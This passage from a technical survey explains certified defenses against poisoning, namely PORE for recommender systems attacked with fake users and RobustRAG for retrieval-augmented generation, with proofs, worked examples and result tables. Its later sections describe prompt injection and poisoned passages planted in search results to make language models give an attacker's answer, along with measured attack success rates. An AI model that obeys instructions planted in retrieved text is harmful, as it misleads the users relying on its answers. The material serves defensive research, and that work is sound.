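| 1 and 3 | item 5 | – | item 1 | – |
| 2 and 3 | – | item 5 | item 1 | – |
| 3 and the fake user | – | – | item 2 | – |
| Result of the vote | item 5 | item 5 | item 1 | item 3 |

User 3 gets one corrupted vote, and the two clean ones outweigh it. All four users get the same recommendation as before the attack.

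Some algorithms might still allow disjoint parts. Item-based recommendation, which Amazon has used, learns how similar items are and predicts a user's missing ratings from that user's own ratings. A system could therefore use similarities learned from one part to predict ratings for users in every part. A vote among disjoint parts would then give a deterministic certificate, while PORE's is probabilistic. Jia and colleagues did not test this.

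### From item probabilities to a guarantee

Suppose the defender could train a base recommender on every possible sample of s users from the n genuine ones. For a given user, the item probability $p_i$ is the share of these base recommenders that would list item i. It cannot exceed s/n, because only that share of the samples includes the user.

When e fake users join, the samples come from n + e users. Among the samples that include the given user, the share that also includes at least one fake user is

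$$\beta = 1 - \binom{n-1}{s-1}\Big/\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}.$$

The other samples contain only genuine users and lead to the same lists as before. In the worst case, every corrupted sample drops a good item i and lists a rival j. Among the user's samples, the support for both items shrinks by the factor 1 − β, and j then gains β. Item i stays ahead if

$$p_i > p_j + \sigma, \qquad \sigma = \frac{s}{n}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

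The attacker's term σ is the lead that a good item needs. Jia and colleagues write it in an equivalent form,

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\binom{n+e}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s} - \frac{s}{n}.$$

To certify r items, the theorem considers what the attacker has to achieve. If fewer than r items from the chosen set are in the final list, at least N − r + 1 places have gone to other items. At least one of the r strongest items in the set is then missing. The attacker must therefore raise N − r + 1 rivals to the level of the set's r-th strongest item or higher. Let $p_{(r)}$ be the probability of that item, and let q be the probability of the weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest rivals. The attack fails if

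$$p_{(r)} > q + \sigma.$$

This single-item bound is pessimistic because it allows every corrupted base recommender to support all the rivals at once. In fact, each one can list only N′ items. The joint bound takes this into account by considering several rivals together. Let $P_c$ be the sum of the probabilities of the c weakest of these rivals. Corrupted base recommenders can add at most N′σ to that sum, and the weakest of the c rivals cannot be above their average. The attack therefore also fails if, for some c from 1 to N − r + 1,

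$$p_{(r)} > \frac{P_c + N'\sigma}{c}.$$

The certified intersection size is the largest r that meets either condition. In practice, PORE trains a limited number of base recommenders and replaces the exact probabilities with Clopper-Pearson bounds, as bagging does for classifiers.

### Up to ten fake users among 943

MovieLens-100k is a dataset of about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. With samples of 200 users, no item probability can exceed 200/943, or 0.212. The table shows what the theorem allows for a final list of ten films. The last two columns assume the best case for the defender, in which no rival gets any votes before the attack and there is no sampling error.

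| Fake users | Share of a user's samples with a fake user | Attacker's term σ | Most films certifiable, N′ = 1 | Most films certifiable, N′ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 0.057 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 37.7% | 0.129 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 50.8% | 0.219 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 69.3% | 0.480 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 2.029 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 92.5% | 2.620 | 0 | 0 |

With three fake users, the attacker controls more than half of the user's votes, and σ is larger than any possible item probability, so the single-item bound cannot certify anything. The joint bound with N′ = 1 still works with up to ten fake users, because the attacker needs ten rivals to keep every good film off the list. With ten fake users, 9.5% of the user's samples are still clean. Ten rivals splitting the other 90.5% get only 9.05% each, so a film that every clean sample supports stays on the list. An eleventh fake user reduces the clean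 share to 7.5%, which is too little to keep the film on the list.

The joint bound also helps in less extreme cases. Suppose N′ = 1 and one good film has an item probability of 0.10, so that nearly half of the user's base recommenders list it. The ten strongest rivals have item probabilities of 0.005 each. The single-item bound guarantees the film a place against one fake user but not against two, because 0.005 + 0.129 exceeds 0.10. For the ten rivals together, $P_c$ is 0.05, and the joint bound holds while σ is below 0.95. It therefore guarantees the film a place against seven fake users, or six after allowing for sampling error with 100,000 base recommenders.

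Choosing N′ involves a trade-off. When each base recommender lists ten items, together they can strongly support all ten places, but each corrupted one can also support ten rival items. In the experiments, smaller values of N′ gave lower certified scores against one fake user but kept the scores above zero against more fake users. The table shows the same pattern.

The sample size s has a similar effect. In the best case with N′ = 1, samples of 100 users would raise the limit from 10 fake users to 21, and samples of 300 would lower it to 6. Smaller samples are less likely to include a fake user but give each base recommender less data. Jia and colleagues found that larger samples gave higher certified scores against very few fake users, but the scores fell faster as the number of fake users grew.

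### Certified precision, recall and F1

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 base recommenders with N = 10 and N′ = 1, each on a sample of 200 users from MovieLens-100k or 500 from MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users and about a million ratings. They used 75% of each user's ratings for training and the other films the user had rated as the chosen set. The base algorithms were item-based recommendation and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns to rank the items a user has rated above the rest. The probability that any user's certified intersection size was wrong was at most 0.001.

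Precision is the share of recommended films that belong to the user's test set, and recall is the share of the test set that the list includes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a test set of m films, the certified versions follow directly from r:

$$\text{precision} \ge \frac{r}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} \ge \frac{r}{m}, \qquad \text{F1} \ge \frac{2r}{N+m}.$$

If r is 3 for a user with 25 test films and a list of ten, the certified precision, recall and F1 score are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.17. Like certified accuracy for classifiers, the average of these scores over all users is pessimistic because it allows a different worst-case attack on each user.

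Jia and colleagues plotted their certified scores as curves. Lai, Zhu and colleagues later ran PORE on MovieLens-100k and reported numerical scores in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023). They used item-based recommendation and lists of ten films, but held back only 15% of the ratings for testing.

| Fake users | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
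| 5 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Without an attack, about one recommendation in five was a film from the user's test set. The certificate guarantees about one in 18 with three fake accounts, and one in 67 with ten. Three accounts are about 0.3% of the users in this dataset, so the certificate is weak for a platform where fake accounts are easy to create.

Larger platforms can certify against more fake users if they keep the samples small. For lists of ten and N′ = 1, the theoretical limit is roughly 2.4 times n/s, and it is 27 fake users for MovieLens-1M with samples of 500. FLCert's limit for federated learning, by contrast, depends only on the number of groups.

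### Why plain bagging certifies nothing

Jia and colleagues also adapted the earlier bagging certificate for classifiers by treating each item as a label. PORE's certified scores were far higher than the adapted certificate's, which fell to zero with one fake user on MovieLens-10M, a dataset of about ten million ratings.

They explain the difference by the joint bound, but the adapted certificate has a more basic problem. It counts every sample that contains a fake user as a possible lost vote, even if the sample leaves out the user who is to receive the recommendation. A corrupted sample of that kind cannot affect the user's list at all. If samples contain no repeated users, the adapted certificate requires a lead of

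$$\frac{s}{n+1-s}$$

to withstand one fake user. For MovieLens-100k with samples of 200, that is 0.269, more than the maximum item probability of 0.212. The required lead is at least s/n for every sample size, so the adapted certificate can never cover even one fake user. PORE's proof counts only the samples that include both the user and a fake user, which lowers the required lead to 0.057.

### Clean performance and cost

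The ensemble recommends about as well as a single model when nobody attacks. The table gives the precision of top-ten lists.

| Dataset and algorithm | Single model | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These results come from samples of 300 users for MovieLens-100k and 1,000 for MovieLens-1M, which are larger than the samples in the main certification experiments. With samples of 300, two fake users are enough to reach more than half of a user's samples. But Jia and colleagues found that clean performance varied little with sample size, so the comparison is probably fair.

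Training takes the most computation. In the MovieLens-100k experiments, training 100,000 base recommenders, each on about a fifth of the users, involves processing as much data as 21,000 ordinary training runs. Training time is proportional to both the number of base recommenders and the sample size. Training can run in parallel, and item-based recommendation is faster than BPR. For MovieLens-10M, the researchers cut the number of base recommenders to 1,000. A small ensemble is enough for good recommendations, but the certificate needs many votes because the statistical bounds have to hold for every film and every user at once.

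The theorem applies to a list ranked by exact item probabilities, which would require training on every possible sample. A real ensemble ranks items by the votes of a limited number of base recommenders, so items with nearly equal probabilities can change places by chance. The error probability of 0.001 covers mistakes in calculating r but not chance differences between the exact ranking and the list that a user sees after an attack.

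### The need for clean ratings

PORE's algorithm requires a rating matrix without fake users and calculates how much damage e additional accounts could do to it. An operator who suspects that fake accounts are already present cannot use the result as they would a Deep Partition Aggregation certificate, which remains valid when the training set is already poisoned. A platform could start from a vetted group of users, such as people with confirmed purchases, but the guarantee would then cover only a recommender trained on that group plus up to e fake users.

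The same reasoning may extend to data that may already contain fake users. The samples without fake users would be the same with or without the attack, so an item that leads a rival by more than β among the user's current votes would also have been ahead on clean data. With such a certificate, which Jia and colleagues did not develop, an operator could identify recommendations that the fake accounts could not have caused, but would still need an upper limit on the number of fake accounts.

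### Limiting the ratings of each fake user

PORE allows a fake user to rate all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100k, while genuine users rated 106 on average. An account with that many ratings would be easy to detect. Jia and colleagues suggested that limiting how many films each fake user can rate could give stronger certificates.

Lai and colleagues added such a limit. Their method, node-aware bi-smoothing, creates each random sample in two ways at once. It deletes each user with probability $p_n$ and each rating of the remaining users with probability $p_e$. A sample is clean if every fake user has lost all of its ratings. With e fake users and at most τ ratings each, the probability of this is

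$$\left(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\right)^e.$$

The rest of the proof, including the joint bound, follows PORE. With a limit of ten ratings per fake user on MovieLens-100k, the certified precision was as follows.

| Fake users | PORE, unlimited ratings | Bi-smoothing, at most ten ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Bi-smoothing raised the certified precision by 45% at three fake users and by 20% at ten. These gains are modest for such a strict limit because a fake user who survives the first step is unlikely to lose all ten of its ratings. Under the formula, the chance is only 0.1% if the method deletes half of all ratings. Deleting 90% raises it to 35%, but genuine users also lose 90% of their ratings. If fake users could submit 106 ratings, as the average genuine user did, the chance would be about one in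 70,000 even with 90% deleted. A limit on ratings therefore helps this method only if it is far below the number ordinary users submit.

### Promoted items

A seller who wants to promote one product needs only one place in each user's list. Even if PORE guaranteed every user nine of their ten original recommendations, the tenth could be the promoted product for everyone. The certificate therefore covers the overall quality of recommendations but does not prevent this kind of attack, which has the clearest commercial motive.

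Jia and colleagues left this problem for future work. A solution would guarantee an upper bound on the number of genuine users who see the promoted item. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measures this exposure experimentally with the target hit ratio, the share of users who get the item in their list among those who have not yet interacted with it.

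Part of PORE's proof could serve as a test of whether a promoted item stays off a single user's list, which is guaranteed if ten other items each lead it by more than σ. But with N′ = 1, the probabilities of all items add up to at most 0.212 in the MovieLens-100k setting, so the weakest of the ten has a probability of at most 0.021. One fake user contributes 0.057, enough to overtake it. With N′ = 10, the test could succeed against one or two fake users if the base recommenders largely agree on all ten items. Promotion is harder to rule out than a general loss of quality because the attacker has to beat only the weakest item on the list.

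In experiments, the danger varies widely with the attack and the system. Yin and colleagues promoted an item to more than 70% of genuine users on a Yelp dataset with only 0.05% fake users. They attacked a federated recommender, where fake users can send any model updates instead of having to submit plausible ratings. *CoSimRec* (2026) tested a bandwagon-style attack on LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, with MovieLens-1M. The attack had essentially no effect up to an injection ratio of 15%, a small effect at 20%, and a clearer one at 25% for both niche and popular films. PORE's theoretical limit on the same dataset is 27 fake users, less than 0.5% of the users. Some of that gap comes from the weakness of a simple attack, and some may come from a conservative certificate.

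### Federated and language-model recommenders

Bi-smoothing appears to be the only certificate that builds on PORE. Nobody seems to have published an extension between 2024 and November 2026. The usual kind of random noise does not suit recommender data, which is an obstacle for other methods. *Robust Recommender System* (2023) points out that smoothing is difficult when inputs are discrete and have specific meanings, such as a user's age group or a film's genre. Sampling or deleting whole users and ratings avoids this difficulty.

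In a federated recommender, the shared model consists of numerical descriptions of the items, and the server combines the clients' updates separately for each item. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) identifies this as a special weakness, because few honest clients update an item that few people have rated, and a handful of malicious clients can outnumber them. Its attacks prevented recommenders, including some with defenses, from converging. Yin and colleagues also found their promotion attack effective against robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

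FLCert's disjoint groups might work here. Each group of clients would train its own item descriptions, and each user's device could produce one list from each group's descriptions. A malicious client would then affect only one vote per user. Combining the lists would still require a rule like PORE's, and the groups would have to be large enough to learn about rarely rated items.

Language-model recommenders read item titles and descriptions, so a seller can make the model favor a product by rewriting its description, without creating any fake users. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that such text can also work on models other than the one the attacker designed it for, and that existing defenses have limited effect against poisoning. Most defenses try to find or repair manipulated data. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes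 detectors that look for suspicious item text. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) removes suspicious entries from a user's history before the model reads it. *GuardAgent* (2026) uses an agent that updates its detection rules as attacks change. None of these methods provides a certificate.

PORE's sampling would not limit the effect of an attack on item text. Each sample includes only some of the users, but a product's description is the same in every sample, so one edited description could influence all the base recommenders. A certificate against this attack would have to count edited descriptions and limit how many votes each one can affect.

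## Retrieved passages: answering from each one separately

Without retrieval, a language model answers from what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever, such as a web search engine, finds the passages most relevant to the question. The system puts the top passages, often about ten, into the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer based on them. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT search and Perplexity all work this way.

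In a retrieval corruption attack, someone gets malicious passages into the search results, for example by editing a Wikipedia page or setting up a website. These passages may contain false statements that support a wrong answer, instructions to the model (prompt injection), or both. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a single poisoned document still changes many answers in systems without a defense. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 of them on the stored knowledge, but only four defenses that mainly protect or repair that knowledge.

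In retrieval-augmented generation, the corrupted data reach an already trained model when it answers, rather than during training as in reinforcement learning, federated learning and recommendation. A partition-and-vote defense therefore needs no additional training. The same language model can serve as every base model by reading a different passage each time, so the extra computation happens when it answers. Because there are only about ten passages to divide, the certified size can only be a few passages.

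Certified accuracy allows for a separate worst-case attack on each test input. In RAG this is realistic, because an attacker can plant a different passage for each question.

### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed the first certified defense against retrieval corruption in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, first presented at a workshop in 2024. Their system, RobustRAG, has the language model answer the question from each passage separately, or answer "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant. A rule then combines the answers into one. If one of ten passages is malicious, it controls only one of the ten answers, whereas it could override the other nine passages if the model read them all together.

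The defender can also put several passages in each group, which gives the model more information for each answer but leaves fewer answers to combine.

The certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the final answer that holds no matter what r malicious passages contain. For question answering, the score is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of this bound over all test questions. For longer texts, the score can be any number an automatic judge assigns.

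### Injected and modified passages

The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the attacker can only inject passages or can also modify existing ones. An injected passage takes up one of the k places in the list, so the lowest-ranked clean passage drops out. After r injections, the top k − r clean passages remain, wherever the malicious ones rank. An attacker who can modify passages may replace any r of the originals, including the most useful ones.

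With one passage per group, the defender knows exactly which answers remain the same after an injection. Larger groups complicate this because RobustRAG fills them in order of rank. An injected passage moves every passage below it down one place, which puts some of them in a different group. Suppose the system divides six passages into the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. If a malicious passage M takes first place, the new pairs are M–1, 2–3 and 4–5. M is in only one pair, but none of the original pairs remains.

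Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) avoids this problem by hashing. RobustRAG's certificate instead checks every place where M could appear, which is feasible with so few passages. The six possible places give three different cases.

| Place of M | Pair that contains M | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | M and 1 | 2–3 and 4–5 |
| 3 or 4 | M and 3 | 1–2 and 4–5 |
| 5 or 6 | M and 5 | 1–2 and 3–4 |

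The defender computes a bound for each case and keeps the lowest. For modifications, the defender must also try every set of passages to remove. With ten passages and three modifications, there are 120 ways to choose the removed passages and 120 ways to place the malicious ones, or 14,400 combinations, including duplicates.

### Majority vote for multiple-choice questions

Answers to multiple-choice questions are labels, so RobustRAG can use a majority vote. To certify against r injected passages, the defender counts the votes from the top k − r clean passages. The winner is safe if it leads by more than r votes, because the malicious passages can add at most r votes to the runner-up. Each corruption in DPA can narrow the lead by two votes, but here each malicious passage narrows it by at most one, because the defender's count already leaves out the passages that the attack pushes off the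 list.

Suppose ten passages produce five votes for answer A, three for B and one each for C and D, and the vote for D comes from the lowest-ranked passage. An injected passage pushes out that lowest-ranked passage and adds a vote for B. A still wins by five to four, so the answer is certified against one injection. An attacker who can modify any passage would instead change a vote for A into a vote for B. That ties A and B at four votes each, and the certificate fails.

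### Counting keywords

A vote over whole free-text answers would count "Geneva" and "It is in Geneva, Switzerland" separately, so RobustRAG's second rule counts keywords instead. From each answer, it extracts informative words, such as names, nouns and numbers, and phrases of neighboring informative words. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so each malicious passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one.

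The rule keeps every keyword whose count reaches the threshold

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\ \beta),$$

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The language model then answers the question again, this time from an alphabetical list of the kept keywords, without the passages.

To certify a question, the defender counts the keywords in the answers from the clean passages. Suppose e of the malicious passages lead to an answer other than "I don't know". The threshold is then $\mu' = \min(\alpha(n+e), \beta)$, where n is the number of clean answers. A keyword with a clean count of at least μ′ is always kept, because injected passages cannot lower a count. A keyword with a clean count below μ′ − e is never kept. The attacker can add any combination of the remaining keywords to the list.

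The defender runs the language model on every list that could result, for every e from 0 to r. The certified bound is the lowest score among the resulting answers. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are more than 32,768 combinations, and the procedure sets the bound to zero instead of trying them all.

Suppose the question is where the World Meteorological Organization has its headquarters, and one of the ten retrieved passages is a malicious injection. Three of the nine clean passages contain nothing relevant. Of the six answers from the others, five name Geneva, and two of those five add Switzerland. The sixth is "Bern or Zurich". If the malicious passage also leads to an answer, there are seven answers and the threshold is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two of them.

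| Keyword | Clean answers that contain it | Effect of one malicious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 5 | none, always kept |
| Switzerland | 2 | none, always kept |
| Bern | 1 | kept if the malicious answer contains it |
| Zurich | 1 | kept if the malicious answer contains it |
| Paris, or any other new word | 0 | none, never kept |

The final list always contains Geneva and Switzerland, and the attacker can add Bern, Zurich, both or neither. The defender runs the model on all four possible lists. The question counts toward certified accuracy only if all four answers contain "Geneva".

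This reasoning holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of malicious answers. Suppose only four of the nine clean passages had led to an answer. The malicious answer would bring the total to five and the threshold to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the final list would include "Paris" although no clean answer mentions it. The attacker could then add any word, so no list of combinations would be complete, and the only safe bound would be zero.

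The published pseudocode has no check for this case. It uses only the keywords from clean answers, so following it exactly would certify some questions wrongly. If the program behind the experiments also lacks the check, some of the certified accuracies for keyword counting are too high. By the same reasoning, certifying against three injected passages requires β greater than 3, because with β = 3, three malicious answers can always put a new word on the list.

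### Adding up next-token probabilities

A list of keywords leaves out much of a long answer. RobustRAG's third rule, secure decoding, instead combines predictions based on each passage while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each passage, the model calculates these probabilities from the question, that passage and the answer so far. The rule skips passages for which "I don't know" has a probability of at least 0.99 and adds up each token's probabilities from the rest.

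At each step, the system writes the leading token if its total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a chosen margin η. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, which an attacker who controls only passages cannot influence directly.

Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, r malicious passages can add at most r to any token's total. Let d be the top token's lead over the runner-up, counting only the clean passages. There are four cases.

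| Lead d on the clean passages | Next token |
|---|---|
| $d > \eta + r$ | the leading token |
| $\lvert\eta - r\rvert < d \le \eta + r$ | the leading token or the no-passage token |
| $0 < d \le \eta - r$ | the no-passage token |
| any other lead | no guarantee, and the bound is zero |

In the second case, the attacker can influence which of the two tokens appears, so the defender follows both. The possible answers form a tree, like the possible runs in COPA-Search, the algorithm that bounds a policy's total reward. The certified bound is the lowest score of any complete answer in the tree.

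In the Geneva example, suppose r = 1 and the model has written "The headquarters are in". Over the six relevant clean passages, the probabilities for "Geneva" add up to 5.1 and those for "Bern" to 0.7, a lead of 4.4. After "Geneva", a comma totals 3.3 and a period 2.5, a lead of 0.8. The result depends on η.

| Margin η | Lead of 4.4 for "Geneva" | Lead of 0.8 for the comma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Geneva" | no guarantee |
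| 1 | "Geneva" | comma or no-passage token |
| 4 | "Geneva" or no-passage token | no-passage token |

With η = 0, the malicious passage can put the period ahead of the comma by 0.2. No other token could catch up, so a finer procedure could follow both possibilities, but the published one stops and sets the bound to zero. With η = 1, a lead of 0.2 is too small to decide the token. The attacker can only force the use of the no-passage token or raise the comma's lead to 1.8, which is enough for the comma to win.

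With η = 4, the attacker can reduce the lead of "Geneva" to 3.4, so the model has to name the city from memory. A larger margin therefore protects well when the model already knows the answer or the sentence makes the next token obvious.

Xiang and colleagues used η = 0 for short answers, so every token needs a clean lead of more than r. For biographies, they tried η = 1, which favors clean performance, and η = 4, which favors robustness. If η is at least r, the fourth case can occur only when two tokens are exactly tied.

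The number of possible answers can double at each branching step, so ten steps can produce 1,024 answers. When a biography had too many possible versions to score, the researchers scored a random sample of 100 and used the lowest score. That score is an estimate, not a certificate, because an unsampled version could score lower.

### Certifying needs clean passages and a reference answer

The certification procedure is separate from the one that answers users' questions. It starts from passages known to be clean and compares the possible answers with a reference answer, and the operator of a live system has neither. Certification therefore works for evaluating RobustRAG on test questions, but users can't rely on it to check whether the answer to a new question is safe. DPA's certificate, by contrast, needs neither clean data nor the correct label.

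A live check would be easy to add for multiple-choice questions. If the winning answer leads by more than 2r votes among the retrieved passages, replacing any r of them could not change the result. The user would then know that r or fewer malicious passages had not caused the answer, though it might still be wrong. The keyword rule would be harder to check because the operator would have to run the model on every possible list before replying.

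### Certified accuracy

The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets: the multiple-choice and free-answer versions of RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, and Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search. Each passage formed its own group, and the certificates covered one injected passage. The language models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all from 2023.

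On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was 71% for Mistral (81% clean), 69% for Llama 2 (78% clean) and 69.6% for GPT-3.5 (76.4% clean). The models would therefore answer about seven in ten questions correctly whatever the injected passage contained. Free-text answers were much harder to certify.

| Model and combining rule | RealtimeQA, clean | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, certified |
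|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, keywords | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral, decoding | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 2, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 56.4% | 37.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

With 100 questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, so the table does not show which rule is better. Both rules certify roughly half of the questions that the system answers correctly without an attack. An uncertified question may be vulnerable, or the procedure may have stopped early and set the bound to zero, as it does when the attacker controls too many keywords.

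The loss in clean accuracy was usually small. Llama 2 reached 61% on RealtimeQA and 57% on Natural Questions without a defense, and about the same with RobustRAG. Two losses on RealtimeQA were larger: Mistral with decoding dropped seven points, and GPT-3.5 with keywords fell from 65.4% to 56.4%.

A model that retrieves nothing cannot be affected by retrieval corruption, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy. Mistral without retrieval answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly, slightly more than the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG could certify. On this dataset, the reason to use RobustRAG with Mistral is therefore its clean accuracy of about 60%. On RealtimeQA, where the answers are often more recent than the model's training data, Mistral without retrieval reached only 8%, so RobustRAG's certified 37–38% is a real gain. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 answered fewer questions correctly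 without retrieval, and RobustRAG's certified accuracy was well above theirs on both datasets.

Allowing the attacker to modify a passage instead of injecting one lowered certified accuracy in every test with Mistral.

| Task and combining rule | One injected passage | One modified passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 37% | 23% |
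| Natural Questions, keywords | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 29% | 13% |

An injection removes the lowest-ranked passage, which probably contributes little to most answers, while a modification can remove the passage that matters most. Injection is the more natural assumption for web search, where an attacker can publish a new page more easily than break into an established one. The figures for modification are more relevant for sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

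### Biographies

The researchers also asked for biographies of 50 people. GPT-4 wrote a reference biography from each person's Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the reference. Any other judge, including a human, could supply the scores, and the guarantee is only as meaningful as those scores.

| Model and combining rule | Clean score | Certified score |
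|---|---|---|
| Mistral, undefended | 78.4 | none |
| Mistral, keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Mistral, decoding, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (estimated) |
| Mistral, decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2, undefended | 71.8 | none |
| Llama 2, keywords | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama 2, decoding, η = 1 | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimated) |
| Llama 2, decoding, η = 4 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Keyword counting lowered Mistral's clean score by almost 14 points, as expected from a rule that reduces each answer to a few phrases. Decoding with η = 1 lowered the score less, but its certified scores are the ones based on samples of 100 possible answers. Mistral scored 59.4 without retrieval, higher than any of its certified scores, so retrieval did not raise the guaranteed minimum here either. Llama 2 scored only 19.6 without retrieval, and every version of RobustRAG guaranteed a much higher score for its biographies.

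### Tests with actual attacks

Xiang and colleagues also ran two known attacks, each with one malicious passage among the ten. In the prompt injection attack, the passage contained an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. In the poisoning attack, it contained false text that GPT-4 wrote to support the wrong answer. For short answers, they repeated the content ten times within the malicious passage to make the attack stronger. The table gives the results on RealtimeQA. An attack counts as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer.

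| Model and attack | Undefended: accuracy | Undefended: attack success | Keywords: accuracy | Keywords: attack success | Decoding: accuracy | Decoding: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompt injection | 5% | 66% | 72% | 15% | 57% | 5% |
| Mistral, poisoning | 16% | 80% | 72% | 15% | 56% | 11% |
| Llama 2, prompt injection | 1% | 97% | 64% | 12% | 59% | 5% |
| Llama 2, poisoning | 9% | 76% | 64% | 11% | 60% | 3% |

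One malicious passage made the undefended systems almost useless. With RobustRAG, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. Keyword counting still gave the attacker's answer in 11–15% of cases, but its accuracy did not fall, so the system would probably have answered these questions wrongly anyway. When few clean passages lead to an answer, the low keyword threshold makes it easy for the attacker's answer to get through.

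Accuracy under these attacks was far above the certified 31–38%, but neither attack was designed to defeat RobustRAG. A stronger attack might add wrong keywords that a few clean answers already contain. Worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and measured figures.

### Group size, more malicious passages and speed

Larger groups improved clean accuracy but weakened the certificates. On RealtimeQA, with Mistral and decoding, groups of three eliminated the seven-point loss in clean accuracy. Ten passages then form only four groups, so one malicious passage can corrupt a quarter of the answers. Certified accuracy fell but stayed above zero. Putting all ten passages into one group would make RobustRAG an ordinary RAG system with no guarantee.

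Retrieving more passages raised both clean and certified accuracy, with smaller gains beyond ten passages because lower-ranked ones add less relevant information. The certificates in this comparison always covered one malicious passage, but retrieving more passages also gives an attacker more slots to fill with malicious ones.

Certified accuracy fell steadily as the number of malicious passages grew. On multiple-choice questions with ten passages, it was above 50% when three were malicious and zero when five were, because the clean passages no longer outnumbered the malicious ones. Higher keyword thresholds helped when several passages were malicious but slightly lowered clean accuracy, because they filtered out more correct words.

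These limits apply to the retrieved passages, not the whole collection. An attacker who gets five pages into the top ten for a question defeats the defense, even if the search engine covers billions of other pages. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the retriever keeps most malicious passages out of the results. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the defense to the retrieval stage.

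RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long to answer as the undefended system, measured with Mistral on one graphics processor. Multiple-choice answers took 0.62 seconds instead of 0.38. Biographies took 9.6 seconds with decoding and 14.9 with keyword counting, compared with 7.7 without a defense. Ten separate calls take less than ten times as long as one call over all the passages because each processes a single passage. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the worked examples in the prompts, which the system had to process again for every passage. The 3.65-fold slowdown occurred with keyword counting and four such examples.

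Decoding also requires access to the model's token probabilities. GPT-3.5's interface could provide probabilities for only one token per call. A long answer would have required a separate set of calls for every token, so the researchers tested only keyword counting on that model.

### Results with later models

Two other papers have tested RobustRAG's keyword rule on models from 2024 and early 2025. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) again placed one malicious passage among ten. The table gives accuracy on the free-answer version of RealtimeQA.

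| Model | Undefended, clean | Keywords, clean | Undefended, prompt injection | Keywords, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 64.2% | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 61.0% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 56.0% | 41.0% | 24.3% | 40.0% |

These models were harder to mislead than those from 2023. The prompt injection succeeded against undefended GPT-4o on 33.4% of the questions, compared with 66% for Mistral and 97% for Llama 2 in the earlier tests. Keyword counting reduced GPT-4o's rate to 4.0%. The defense is still useful, but its benefit is now smaller relative to the loss in clean accuracy, which is between 6 and 15 points.

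Part of the difference comes from the test. For Mistral with keywords, Choudhary and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 56% on RealtimeQA, while the original paper reported 71%. They used a stricter definition of a correct response, under which it must not contain the attacker's answer, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

The loss is largest for long texts. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RobustRAG, found that keyword counting lowered GPT-4o-mini's clean score for biographies from 81.0 to 61.2, but its clean accuracy on RealtimeQA only from 77% to 71%. When the last of ten passages contained a prompt injection, however, the undefended model's biography score dropped to 9.8, while RobustRAG's was 61.4.

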